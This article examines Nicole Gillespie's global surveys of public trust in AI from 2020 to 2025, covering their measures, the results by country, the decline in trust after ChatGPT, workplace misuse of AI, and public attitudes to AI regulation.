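# Nicole Gillespie's global surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence

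## How Gillespie measures trust in AI, and the surveys of 2020 to 2022

Nicole Gillespie is a management scholar who studies trust in organisations. Since 2020 she has led four surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence (AI), in partnership with the accounting and advisory firm KPMG. The first covered Australia alone. The fourth, which ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries.

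Her other research is about trust at work. In 2016, for instance, she published a study with Antoinette Weibel and four others of how an employer's controls affect its employees' trust. She ran the 2022 survey from the University of Queensland, where she was a professor of management and led the Trust, Ethics and Governance Alliance research group, according to the university's project page for the survey, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. By the fourth survey she had moved to Melbourne Business School as its Chair of Trust, her title in the University of Melbourne's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Steve Lockey, a research fellow at the school, led that survey with her and had also worked on the previous one.

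### Trust, belief and approval

Scholars of organisations tend to define trust by what a person is willing to risk. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, apply this idea to AI, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. People make themselves vulnerable mainly by relying on the system's output, which may be wrong, or by giving it information about themselves, which may leak. In return, they expect accuracy, helpfulness, privacy and security.

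Gillespie measures trust separately from perceived trustworthiness, which is the belief that a system is accurate and safe. Holding that belief puts nothing at risk, so it is not yet trust. She also separately measures acceptance, which is how far a person approves of the use of AI, whether or not they would rely on it themselves.

A person can find an AI system trustworthy without trusting it or fully accepting its use. Suppose a man thinks that software that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer is accurate, and that the company behind it is careful with people's pictures. He finds the software trustworthy, but he does not trust it enough to upload a photograph of his own mole, or to skip the doctor if the software called the mole harmless. His acceptance is moderate, because he thinks clinics should use it in a town with no skin specialist but is less sure about where he lives. If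 a pollster asked him a single question about "trust in AI", he could answer about trustworthiness, trust or acceptance, depending on what he took the question to mean.

Across a whole population, perceived trustworthiness, trust and acceptance tend to go together. In the 2024 survey, the correlation between perceived trustworthiness and trust was 0.79, and between trust and acceptance 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, here about 62% and 49%. The correlation between trust and how much people use AI was lower still, at 0.48, so many people could use AI often without trusting it much.

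### The questions and the counting

Gillespie adapted her trust measure from a scale she published in 2012. The 2024 version has seven items, on which people rate how willing they are to rely on an AI system's information or content, or to share information about themselves so that the system can perform a task. One item is a direct question about willingness to trust AI systems. Perceived trustworthiness is measured separately with nine statements that people agree or disagree with, such as that most AI applications produce accurate output or are safe and secure to use. These are modeled on a 2002 scale from research by D. Harrison McKnight and colleagues on trust in online commerce. One group of statements covers ability, and the other covers safe and ethical use. The 2022 questionnaire had eight items on trust and 14 on trustworthiness.

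Gillespie and colleagues checked whether the items within each measure were statistically consistent with one another, and in 2024 they were. This check cannot show whether someone who ticks "willing" would follow an AI system's advice when something depended on it, and the surveys do not test behaviour.

The team measures trust on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. The reports count people who answer "somewhat willing" or higher as willing, and group everyone at the midpoint or below as "wary". That word is easy to misread as "unwilling". In 2025 the University of Melbourne announced that more than half of people were "unwilling to trust AI", although that share included people who had chosen the middle answer.

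The surveys measure acceptance on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and count the middle answer, "moderately", as acceptance. A person who chooses the middle answer on both the trust and acceptance questions is therefore classed as wary of AI and accepting of it. The reports emphasize that people accept AI without trusting it. Some of that gap is surely real, but some of it comes from counting the middle answer as a no for trust and a yes for acceptance.

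### From Australia to 17 countries

The first survey, in 2020, measured Australians' trust in AI. The second, in 2021, covered five countries, and the third, in late 2022, covered 17. The 2022 team compared its results with those from 2020 for Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. The University of Queensland reports that trust in AI had risen in all five, as had awareness of AI and of its use in common applications. But people were no more likely than before to think that laws and safeguards protected them from the risks of AI, and no more confident in the institutions that develop, use and govern it.

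KPMG has been a partner throughout, and its money supports Gillespie's own post. Two grants paid for the 2022 survey, one from the Australian government to the University of Queensland's AI Collaboratory and the other called the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust grant. The university's researchers led the design, fieldwork, analysis and reporting, with KPMG staff as advisers. One of those advisers, Ali Akbari, is also listed last among the 2023 report's five authors. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2024 survey, partly through a "Chair in Trust" partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. The academic team took advice from a board that included people from industry, and says it did the research independently.

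### What the 2022 survey found

More than 17,000 people took part in 2022, in samples that matched each country's population on age, gender and region. The researchers chose countries that led their regions in AI activity and readiness. Six were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Finland and Estonia) and five in the south and east of Asia (China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). The other six were the United States, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, Israel and Australia. The researchers asked about AI in general and about four uses that were spreading quickly and likely to affect many people: healthcare, public safety and security, human resources (hiring and managing staff), and recommender systems (which suggest things to consumers).

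Across the 17 countries, 39% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 61% were wary. Each country's sample had about a thousand people, and the team's combined scores match a plain average of the countries, so Estonia counts for as much as India. The 39% therefore describes a typical country among AI's regional leaders. Weighting countries by population would raise it, because India and China were among the most trusting.

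The country figures come from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a companion volume of national results. Seven of the 17 give an idea of the range:

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Accept AI | Willing to trust AI at work | Think regulation necessary | Think current safeguards sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 95% | 83% | 56% | 74% |
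| Brazil | 56% | 87% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Australia | 34% | 55% | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| Canada | 32% | 56% | 37% | 73% | 28% |
| France | 31% | 65% | 39% | 67% | 29% |
| Estonia | 26% | 73% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
| Finland | 16% | 63% | 26% | 78% | 25% |

The main divide was between the four emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) and the Western countries, where people were warier of AI and less convinced that its benefits outweigh its risks. In China, 81% thought the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 40% in France. Part of this divide may come from who answers online surveys. In emerging economies, these respondents are usually younger, better educated and more urban than the general population, and in 2022 young and university-educated people were more trusting. In Australia, for example, 42% of graduates trusted AI, compared with 27% of people without a degree.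 When Gillespie and colleagues found the same problem in the 2024 data, they adjusted for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. This makes it somewhat more likely that the 2022 differences were real too, though the adjustment didn't correct for respondents being more urban.

Finns trusted AI the least of the 17 nations surveyed, yet a larger share of them accepted it than of Australians or Canadians. They also rated their own understanding of AI higher than other Westerners did, and fewer than four in ten felt fearful or worried. Estonians showed a similar pattern of low trust, high acceptance and little fear. Low trust in these two countries does not seem to reflect alarm. People there may find AI useful but still want to check its work, although the survey cannot confirm this. The French were more torn, with 64% feeling optimistic about AI and 68% fearful of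 it, the highest level of fear in the survey.

Across the whole sample, about 85% of people expected a range of benefits from AI and 73% were concerned about the risks, especially cybersecurity. Only half thought the benefits outweighed the risks. People had more faith in what AI can do than in its safety, security and fairness.

Trust also depended on how AI was used, with people most willing to trust it in healthcare and less willing in human resources. A small majority, 55%, were comfortable with AI at work when it automated tasks or informed managers' decisions, as long as it wasn't used to manage people. They preferred decisions with some AI involvement to decisions by humans alone, but wanted humans to keep control. In all seven countries in the table, more people were willing to trust AI at work than in general, by five to 16 percentage points. The two columns may describe slightly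 different groups, however. In the 2024 survey, only people with jobs answered the questions about work, and they were younger than the sample as a whole.

According to the University of Queensland, most people outside China and India expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but the national figures show exceptions. In Brazil, 48% thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated and 41% disagreed. In Finland and Estonia, just under half disagreed.

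Gillespie's team also asked whom people trusted to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. People had the most confidence in national universities, research institutions and defence organisations, with 76% to 82% expressing at least moderate confidence in them. They had the least in governments and commercial organisations, which the project page points out are increasingly using AI. About a third of people had little or no confidence in either. Confidence again varied widely between countries. Finns had more confidence in their government (73%) than in companies (60% to 64%). In Australia, 41% had little or no confidence in commercial organisations. In China, 99% expressed at least moderate confidence in the government, though this figure probably reflects, in part, what people there feel free to say in a survey.

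Across the 17 countries, 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, with a majority in every country except India. Only 39% thought existing regulations, laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe to use. Demand for regulation was strongest in some of the countries where trust was weakest, as the last columns of the table show. It was weaker in China, where most people thought the existing safeguards were sufficient.

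According to the project page, people expect some form of external, independent oversight of AI. This fits France, where 64% favoured a dedicated AI regulator and 54% favoured regulation by industry. Australians backed a dedicated regulator and regulation by government equally, at 72%. The conclusion fits Brazil less well, since 78% of Brazilians supported regulation by industry and only 66% supported a dedicated regulator. Respondents could approve of several arrangements, and many did, so the figures show what people would accept more than what they would choose. In addition, 97% said that a set of principles for trustworthy AI mattered to their trust, and Gillespie later based much of her advice to organisations on this result.

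Most respondents (82%) had heard of AI, but about half were unclear about how and when organisations use it, and 41% did not know that it was a key part of common applications, including ones they used.

### Two figures for the same year

The team finished this survey just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It contained no questions about generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and few respondents are likely to have talked with such a system. Because of this timing, the survey has become the baseline for measuring how public trust has changed since.

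But the 2025 report states that 52% of people in the 17 countries were willing to rely on AI systems in 2022, whereas the original figure for willingness to trust them was 39%. The figures for single countries can differ by a similar amount. Brazil's is 56% in the 2023 report and 67% in the 2025 report.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The 39% combines willingness to rely on AI with willingness to share information with it, and covers AI in general and all four specific uses. To compare 2022 with 2024, the researchers had to limit the measure to reliance items that were the same or nearly the same in both surveys, and to AI in general, healthcare and human resources.

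The narrower choice of uses cannot explain a jump of 13 points. In the 2023 results, the figures for those three uses ran from 36% to 44%, so their average could not be 52%. Leaving out the questions about sharing information may have added something. The average scores suggest a further cause. Finland's average for reliance was 3.4 out of 7 in both 2022 and 2024, but the published share of Finns willing to trust AI rose from 16% to 25%. Estonia's average for reliance in 2022 was 4.1, just above the middle of the scale, and 26% were willing to trust AI. Israel's average trust score in 2024 was also 4.1, but over half were willing to trust AI.

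Most likely, the team changed the cut-off at which an average over several items counts as "willing". Someone who answers three questions with 4, 4 and 5 averages 4.3. She counts as willing if the average only has to exceed the midpoint of 4, but as undecided, and therefore wary, if it has to reach 5 ("somewhat willing"). Because so many people are close to the middle, such a change could easily move the share counted as willing by ten points or more. This is an inference from the numbers, and the exact rule behind the 39% remains uncertain. Even so, the 39% should not be compared with the 46% who were willing to trust AI in the 2024 survey. That comparison suggests trust rose, but it fell on the questions that Gillespie's team asked the same way both times.

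## The 47-country survey of 2024–25 and the change since ChatGPT

The fourth survey began two years after the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie and colleagues questioned 48,340 adults, just over a thousand in each of the 47 countries. The research firm Dynata recruited them from its online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The team excluded anyone who rushed or failed attention checks.

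Respondents read a short definition of AI, and the team then randomly assigned each of them one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff ("human resources AI"), or AI in general. Each person's answers about trust, acceptance, benefits and risks refer only to that subject. Because the assignment was random, differences between the four groups should come from the kind of AI they were asked about. The headline figures average all four groups, so they partly reflect views of human resources AI, and only 21% of the people asked about it had any experience with it.

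### Who answered

Most of the national samples matched the population on age, gender and region, but those from emerging economies contained far too many graduates, who made up 87% of the Indian sample, 82% of the Egyptian and 78% of the Nigerian. In eight countries, including China, Greece and Israel, the samples had too few people over 65. Gillespie and colleagues call this shortfall slight on the survey's method page, but in Slovenia only 11% of respondents were over 65, when the share should have been 27%.

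The differences between countries remained after the team adjusted for age and education, but no adjustment can recover the views of Indians whom online panels never reach. Only about 130 of the Indian respondents had no degree, and they too had joined such a panel. The team also did not adjust for income, although it found that income and AI training had the strongest links with attitudes to AI of the personal characteristics it examined. The gap between India and Finland is so wide that sampling is unlikely to be the cause, but its exact size is uncertain.

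### Trust, acceptance and use

Across the 47 countries, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Between 42% and 45% were willing to trust generative AI, human resources AI and AI in general, compared with 52% for healthcare AI, which was the most trusted use in 42 countries. Even with healthcare AI, more people were willing to share their information (57%) than to rely on the system's output (48%).

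People had more confidence in AI's ability than in its safety. On average, 65% of people thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, while 52% thought they were safe and ethical to use. In Finland, about half thought AI provided a helpful service, and only a third thought it was safe and secure.

The survey also found that 72% of respondents accept the use of AI. This includes 39% who chose the middle answer, "moderately", and 33% who accept it highly or completely.

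In the survey, 66% of people said they intentionally use AI tools "on a regular basis", but the team counted anyone who uses them at least every few months. Only 38% used AI weekly or daily. The online panels may also attract heavier users, which would inflate these figures. In Australia, 50% counted as regular users in late 2024, yet the Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) describes a report with Google that found slightly fewer than half had used generative AI at all. Gillespie's question also covered other tools, such as voice assistants, which could account for some of the difference.

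### Advanced and emerging economies

Trust was much lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%), as classified by the International Monetary Fund. Acceptance (65% against 84%) and regular use (58% against 80%) were also lower in advanced economies. The global figure of 46% therefore depends partly on the mix of countries surveyed, which included 30 advanced economies and 17 emerging ones.

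| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Have had AI training | Think benefits outweigh risks | Graduates in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 92% | 71% | 74% | 78% |
| India | 76% | 92% | 64% | 55% | 87% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% | 42% | 45% | 61% |
| Japan | 28% | 50% | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Finland | 25% | 55% | 31% | 32% | 35% |

Norway was the most trusting of the advanced economies. Its sample had almost the same share of graduates as Japan's but about twice the level of trust, another sign that education alone cannot explain the differences between countries. The team suggests that Norwegians trust AI more because they have more training in it, use it more at work and trust their government's use of it. Trust also varied a lot within the advanced and emerging groups. Poland counts as an emerging economy, but only 41% of Poles were willing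 to trust AI, the same as in the United States.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that AI has more to offer people in emerging economies. A tool that reads medical scans, for example, is more useful in a town with few doctors. The survey answers on benefits and risks fit this explanation quite well. In emerging economies 90% expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones, but the share concerned about risks was almost the same (78% and 79%).

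People in some countries may tend to pick higher answers whatever the question, but that can't explain the whole gap. If it did, they should also have reported more concern and more worry, but they reported the same concern and less worry (56% against 64%).

### Benefits and risks

Worldwide, 42% thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32% thought the opposite and 26% saw them as balanced. In the advanced economies, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%. Australians were the least likely to see more benefit than risk, at 30%.

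The most widely expected benefits were practical, such as efficiency and less time on repetitive tasks. According to the 2025 report, 73% of people have experienced or observed benefits from AI and 43% have experienced or observed harms, but the team put these questions only to people who had experience of the kind of AI they were assigned, according to an endnote. That was 59% of those asked about AI in general, 50% for generative AI, 21% for human resources AI and 18% for healthcare AI. The four groups were about equal in size, so only around 37% of the sample answered. Roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed therefore reported benefits, and about one in six reported harms.

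The whole sample did answer the questions about concern. The questionnaire listed 13 risks:

- cybersecurity (85% at least moderately concerned)
- loss of human interaction (83%)
- misinformation, deskilling, and loss of privacy or intellectual property (82% each)
- manipulation or harmful use (81%)
- job loss (80%)
- system failure, and the undermining of human rights (79% each)
- inaccurate outcomes (77%)
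- unequal access (76%)
- environmental impact (69%)
- bias (68%)

None of these risks is about AI escaping human control. "System failure" and "manipulation or harmful use" come closest, but a respondent could worry about both without thinking of an AI system that resists correction. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much the public fears losing control of AI. The team drew up the list after pilot surveys with open-ended questions, so perhaps few people raised the subject.

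### What changed after ChatGPT

The team repeated some questions from its 2022 survey in the 17 countries that survey covered. The respondents were different people, so the comparison shows how populations changed, not how individuals did.

| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 | Countries that moved the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% | 43% | 12 |
| See AI as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | 13 |
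| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% | 15 |
| Think benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 41% | 15 |

The average score for willingness to rely fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale. This modest shift was enough to move many people near the midpoint out of the "willing" group. Japan had the largest fall, from 43% to 21%. In Brazil, the share who thought the benefits outweigh the risks dropped from 71% to 44%, and worry rose from 49% to 75%. South Korea went against the trend in one respect, with excitement about AI rising from 57% to 75%.

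The rise in the headline trust figure from 39% to 46% is misleading because the measure changed. The longer list of countries explains little of the rise, since the 17 repeated countries average about 45% on the 2024 measure. Headline trust rose by two percentage points in Australia (34% to 36%), Canada (32% to 34%) and France (31% to 33%), but on the questions that the team repeated, the average score for willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.4 points in all three.

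The growth in AI use at work is also hard to measure because the survey question changed. The share of employees who said their organisation uses AI rose from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024. In 2022 they could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated the extent of use from "not at all" to "a very large extent", and the team counted even "a small extent" as use. An employee who had only heard that the marketing department was trying AI might well have answered "don't know" in 2022 and "a small extent" in 2024. The 2022 figure was probably too low anyway, since 54% of employees said that year that they used AI at work themselves. That share rose to 67% in 2024, though the question about personal use also changed slightly. Organisations' use of AI surely grew a great deal, but it may not have doubled.

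No fifth survey seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page lists coverage of the 2025 report only. More recent polls cover different questions. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,442 Australians by the market research firm Conjointly. Only 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, software that acts on their behalf, and half would not let one do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. These results are consistent with continued caution in Australia, but they can't extend the trend, because letting software act for you is a bigger step than relying on its answers.

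### Did experience make people more careful?

Gillespie and her colleagues think trust fell because people got to know AI better. As employees ran into errors and "hallucinations" (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact), they went through what the team calls "a healthy recalibration of expectations". This is plausible, since inaccurate results were among the most common bad experiences, reported by 54% of those asked.

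If exposure to errors lowered trust, trust should have fallen most where use grew most, but the country figures, which allow only a rough test, do not show that pattern. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell further than anywhere else, but the share of employees using AI barely moved, from 49% to 51%. The United States had the largest rise in employee use, from 37% to 66%, and trust in AI at work there edged up. Across all 17 countries, the published averages give a correlation of about zero between the growth in employee use and the change in willingness to rely on AI. Trust in AI at work held up best where use grew most, with a correlation of about 0.75.

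Seventeen rounded averages are weak evidence. India and China had little room for growth, because 89% of their employees already used AI in 2022. Errors could also have made individual users more careful without the effect showing up in national figures. Even so, the pattern is not the one to expect if the explanation were right.

Two other facts count against this explanation. People rated their own knowledge of AI no higher in 2024 than in 2022 (2.6 out of 5 both times), which is odd if they had been learning its limits. And the comparison over time leaves out generative AI, the kind most associated with hallucinations. People's experience of chatbots may still have affected their answers about "AI in general". But they may also have been thinking of a different technology in 2024 than in 2022, or people who hardly use AI may have grown wary from what they read and heard. Deciding between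 these explanations would require a survey that followed the same people over time.

### Conduct at work and in study

Many people don't check AI's work, though one might expect them to if experience had made them more careful. The team asked 32,352 people with jobs about AI at work, and 2,499 students about AI in their studies. The figures below cover only those who use AI. The reports' headline shares include people who answered "rarely", so the table also gives the share who answered "sometimes" or more often.

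| Conduct | Employees: ever | Employees: at least sometimes | Students: ever | Students: at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% | 76% | 49% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 56% | 31% | 65% | 39% |
| Put in less effort because of AI | 72% | 51% | 81% | 60% |
| Felt unable to finish work without AI | 66% | 43% | 77% | 53% |

Among employees who use AI, 57% had avoided saying so or had presented its output as their own, and about 40% did these things at least sometimes. One article that Melbourne Business School lists has a headline about over half of workers hiding their AI use from their bosses, but the 57% is a share of employees who use AI, not of all workers.

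The survey doesn't establish why people hide their AI use. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers of the University of Southern California found that mistrust within organisations discourages workers from being open about using AI, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*. Pressure may also matter. Almost half of the employees in Gillespie's survey feared being left behind if they did not use AI, and those under more strain at work reported more careless use.

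Among employees who use AI, 48% had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into a public AI tool, and 34% did so at least sometimes. More of them used free public tools for work (70%) than tools from their employer (42%).

Such uploads were more common where employers had rules. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported them, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may not work and that a policy alone does not guarantee compliance.

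The figures don't show that rules make things worse. Employers are more likely to write a policy when their staff already use AI heavily or after a leak, and people who use AI more have more chances to misuse it. The team found that frequent use strongly predicts misuse and adjusted for it when comparing age and income groups, but reports no such adjustment when comparing policies. A ban could still do some harm if it leaves employees without an approved tool and those who want AI turn to a public one. To find out, researchers would have to measure uploads in the same organisations before and after a rule came in.

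Training shows a similar pattern, and here the team did adjust for how often people use AI. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to use AI carelessly or inappropriately (63% against 46%), but also more likely to question its output and their own use of it most or all of the time (53% against 40%). The same person can do both, for example by carefully checking the figures in a client report and then pasting the client's details into a free chatbot.

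## What the public wants from AI regulation

In the 2024 survey, 70% of people agreed that AI regulation is needed, 17% disagreed and 13% were unsure. Agreement ranged from 48% in India, the only country without a majority, to 86% in Finland. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed twice, agreement was 71% in both 2022 and 2024, so the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have made little difference to support for regulation, even though people grew more worried about AI.

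Gillespie and colleagues call this a "strong public mandate for AI regulation". When the University of Melbourne announced the results, Gillespie went further and spoke of a mandate for "stronger regulation and governance of AI". The questionnaire presented the statement "Regulation of AI is needed", replacing "AI" with the respondent's assigned subject, such as human resources AI. Someone who thinks existing privacy law already regulates AI adequately can agree with that statement, so answers to other questions are needed to tell whether people want more regulation than they have.

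### Is the current law enough?

Respondents rated four statements about current safeguards: that AI is adequately regulated, that the law helps make its use safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable. Overall, 43% agreed, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral. The 2025 report says that a majority, 57%, "disagree or are unsure", and the key findings by Gillespie and colleagues say that regulation is "falling short of public expectations". But more people agreed than disagreed that the safeguards were adequate, and the 57% is a majority only because it includes the neutral answers, as with the word "wary".

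Doubts about AI safeguards were more common in advanced economies, where 37% agreed that the safeguards were adequate and about 43% disagreed, by a simple average of the published country figures. More than half disagreed in eight countries: New Zealand (58%), Finland and Sweden (both 57%), Australia (56%), Canada and Ireland (both 55%), the United States (54%) and France (51%). But in 28 of the 47 countries, more people agreed than disagreed. In India, 73% thought the safeguards were adequate, compared with 23% in Finland, Japan and New Zealand.

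The 43% can't be compared directly with the 39% from 2022 because the list of countries changed. In the 17 countries surveyed both times, the average score stayed at 4.0, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. But averages in some countries moved in opposite directions, falling from 4.1 to 3.7 in Germany and rising from 3.4 to 4.0 in South Korea.

The survey also asked whether there is too much regulation of AI. In advanced economies, 20% agreed, 45% disagreed and 35% were neutral or didn't know. In emerging economies, 38% agreed and 32% disagreed. A majority agreed in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. People in advanced economies therefore lean towards stronger regulation, while people in emerging economies are divided.

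### What people know about the law

Only 17% of respondents knew of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so at least a quarter of all respondents must have rated the safeguards as adequate without knowing of one. The answers probably measure people's general confidence more than their opinion of the law.

| Country | Know of a law or policy on AI | Think safeguards adequate | Think them inadequate |
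|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49% | 69% | 14% |
| Norway | 32% | 51% | 35% |
| Latvia | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Singapore | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| Estonia | 24% | 47% | 33% |
| Switzerland | 24% | 47% | 35% |
| Finland | under 17% | 23% | 57% |
| Czech Republic | 5% | 36% | 39% |

Norway, Latvia, Singapore, Estonia and Switzerland had the highest awareness among the advanced economies, and they and Lithuania rated their safeguards best. This fits the team's suggestion that people rate safeguards poorly partly because they don't know about them. But people who trust their government may both pay more attention to what it does and think better of it, in which case publicity alone would change little.

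The content of the law seems to matter less. Latvia and Finland are both covered by the European Union's AI Act, yet Latvians were more than twice as likely as Finns to find the safeguards adequate. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in EU countries were no more aware of regulation than people in other advanced economies, and thought it no more adequate.

The team attributes this to timing. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, just after the survey closed. This explanation is reasonable, but only a later survey could test it. Evidence from other countries is mixed. China and Singapore had some of the broadest AI rules at the time, and people there rated their safeguards well, but India, which was still debating its law, had the highest rating.

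### Who wants regulation most

Among high earners, defined as people who placed their household in the top three of ten income steps, 54% thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of people on middle and low incomes. High earners were also more likely to think existing regulation was sufficient (69%, compared with 28% of low earners). Among people aged 55 and over, 79% wanted regulation, compared with 61% of those under 35.

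The team found similar levels of concern about AI's risks across income and age groups, but the groups differed in how much they expected to gain. Among high earners, 90% expected benefits from AI, compared with 74% of low earners. Perhaps people with less to gain see less reason to put up with the risks. Part of the income gap may also reflect where respondents live. Online panels in emerging economies tend to attract richer people, and the published figures pool all 47 countries. The high earners may therefore include a large share of Indians and Nigerians, who are more satisfied with current safeguards whatever their income.

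### Laws against misinformation

Support was strongest for action on false content made with AI. Among respondents, 88% agreed that there should be laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation, and 86% wanted news and social media companies to check facts more strictly. The same share wanted those companies to make sure people can detect AI-generated content, for example through watermarks. The reports' headline figure of 87% combines all three demands, so it does not measure support for laws alone.

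Seventy percent of respondents found it hard to trust information online because they couldn't tell whether it was real, and 64% were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Only 47% felt confident that they could identify AI-generated misinformation.

Still, people can easily agree with a proposal to prevent misinformation without agreeing on what counts as misinformation. The question didn't specify who would decide this, or what would happen to people who posted something judged false. The statement that 88% accepted fits both a law that requires labels on synthetic video and a law that lets a ministry take down articles.

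### Who should regulate

The survey offered five possible regulators, and respondents rated each one separately.

| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together (co-regulation) | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
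| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

At least 60% of people in every country surveyed supported international law on AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people understand how hard it is for one government to control multinational companies. They also report that most countries prefer government regulation or co-regulation to an independent regulator or industry self-regulation. The preference is slight, because only seven points separate co-regulation from the independent regulator, which came last.

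Every option for who should regulate AI won majority support, so advocates can cite the one they prefer. In iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, an article on the 2022 survey, KPMG Australia partner James Mabbott said that many Australians wanted an independent AI regulator. The data supported him, but Australians had backed regulation by government just as widely. A technology company could just as fairly cite the 65% who would have industry regulate AI.

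People can also want their government to regulate AI without trusting it to develop or use AI itself. Two in five people had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. Someone might, for example, distrust a ministry's software for assessing welfare claims and still want the state to police what companies do.

### Is this a mandate?

All these questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement, especially when they have no firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Many respondents can't have had a firm view, since 83% were unaware of any AI law or policy.

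The results show signs that some respondents tended to agree with whatever statement they were given. In India, 48% agreed that AI regulation was needed, but at least 60% agreed that international law should regulate AI. At least 12% of Indian respondents therefore endorsed a regulator without having agreed that regulation was needed. Some may have reasonably read the second question as "if AI is regulated, who should do it?" The team removed people who repeatedly gave the same answer and also failed an attention check, but this catches careless respondents better than agreeable ones.

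The question about too much regulation helps check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, because agreeing with it suggests less demand for regulation. In advanced economies, people disagreed by more than two to one, so acquiescence can't explain the demand for regulation there. In emerging economies, slightly more people agreed than disagreed, so acquiescence is harder to rule out.

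The stable 71% is weaker evidence of a mandate for regulation than it looks. Different people gave the same answer two years later, so the first result was no fluke, but a question that encourages agreement will do so in every survey. Gillespie and colleagues also cite other surveys that found public support for regulation, including one in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and one by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme. These make it less likely that one questionnaire's wording produced the result. The most useful comparison would be with polls that make people choose, for instance between a government that regulates AI too little and one that regulates it too much.

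A larger problem is that none of the survey's questions on regulation includes a drawback. If a regulator's tests kept a tool for reading medical scans out of hospitals for two years, some of the 86% of Finns who want regulation would object to the delay, especially if they were waiting for a scan. Respondents also did not have to rank AI against housing or hospitals as a priority for their government. The survey shows that, at least in advanced economies, a government that regulated AI would meet little opposition in principle. It does not show a mandate in the usual political sense, which would mean that voters had put regulation ahead of something else they wanted.

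### Gillespie's advice to governments

Gillespie and her colleagues ask policymakers to look for gaps in current law and to speed up "effective and enforceable" regulation, both national and international. They want governments to work with technical experts, coordinate standards across borders, and tell people what rights they already have. For example, some people may not know that the AI Act gives them a right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The team also recommends investing in public education about AI and in methods against misinformation. They argue that clear rules would help industry too, by giving companies certainty.

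The advice on publicity follows from the survey's finding that few people know of any AI law. The call for speed suits New Zealand or Finland better than India or Egypt, where most people thought there was already too much regulation. The team does not say how strict the rules should be, and its recommendations to policymakers don't endorse any country's model.

*Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, called on the Australian government to reinstate mandatory safeguards ("guardrails") for high-risk uses of AI such as medical diagnosis and employment decisions. It quoted Gillespie in support of a separate proposal for digital literacy programs, which she called an important foundation for trust.

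### The law in the European Union and Australia

When the 2025 report came out, most of the AI Act was due to apply by 2 August 2026. Since that date the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Australia was still debating an AI law in late 2024. By December 2025 the government had shelved the guardrails in favour of a National AI Plan that relied on existing law, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*. The article reports that the chair of the Tech Council of Australia met ministers in May 2025 and that the council argued existing regulation was sufficient. It adds that this doesn't prove the meeting decided the outcome. Bello y Villarino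 and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that the plan had little more than "a single dot point" on safety. The government decided against the main new safeguards on offer about a year after 56% of Australians had judged the existing ones inadequate.

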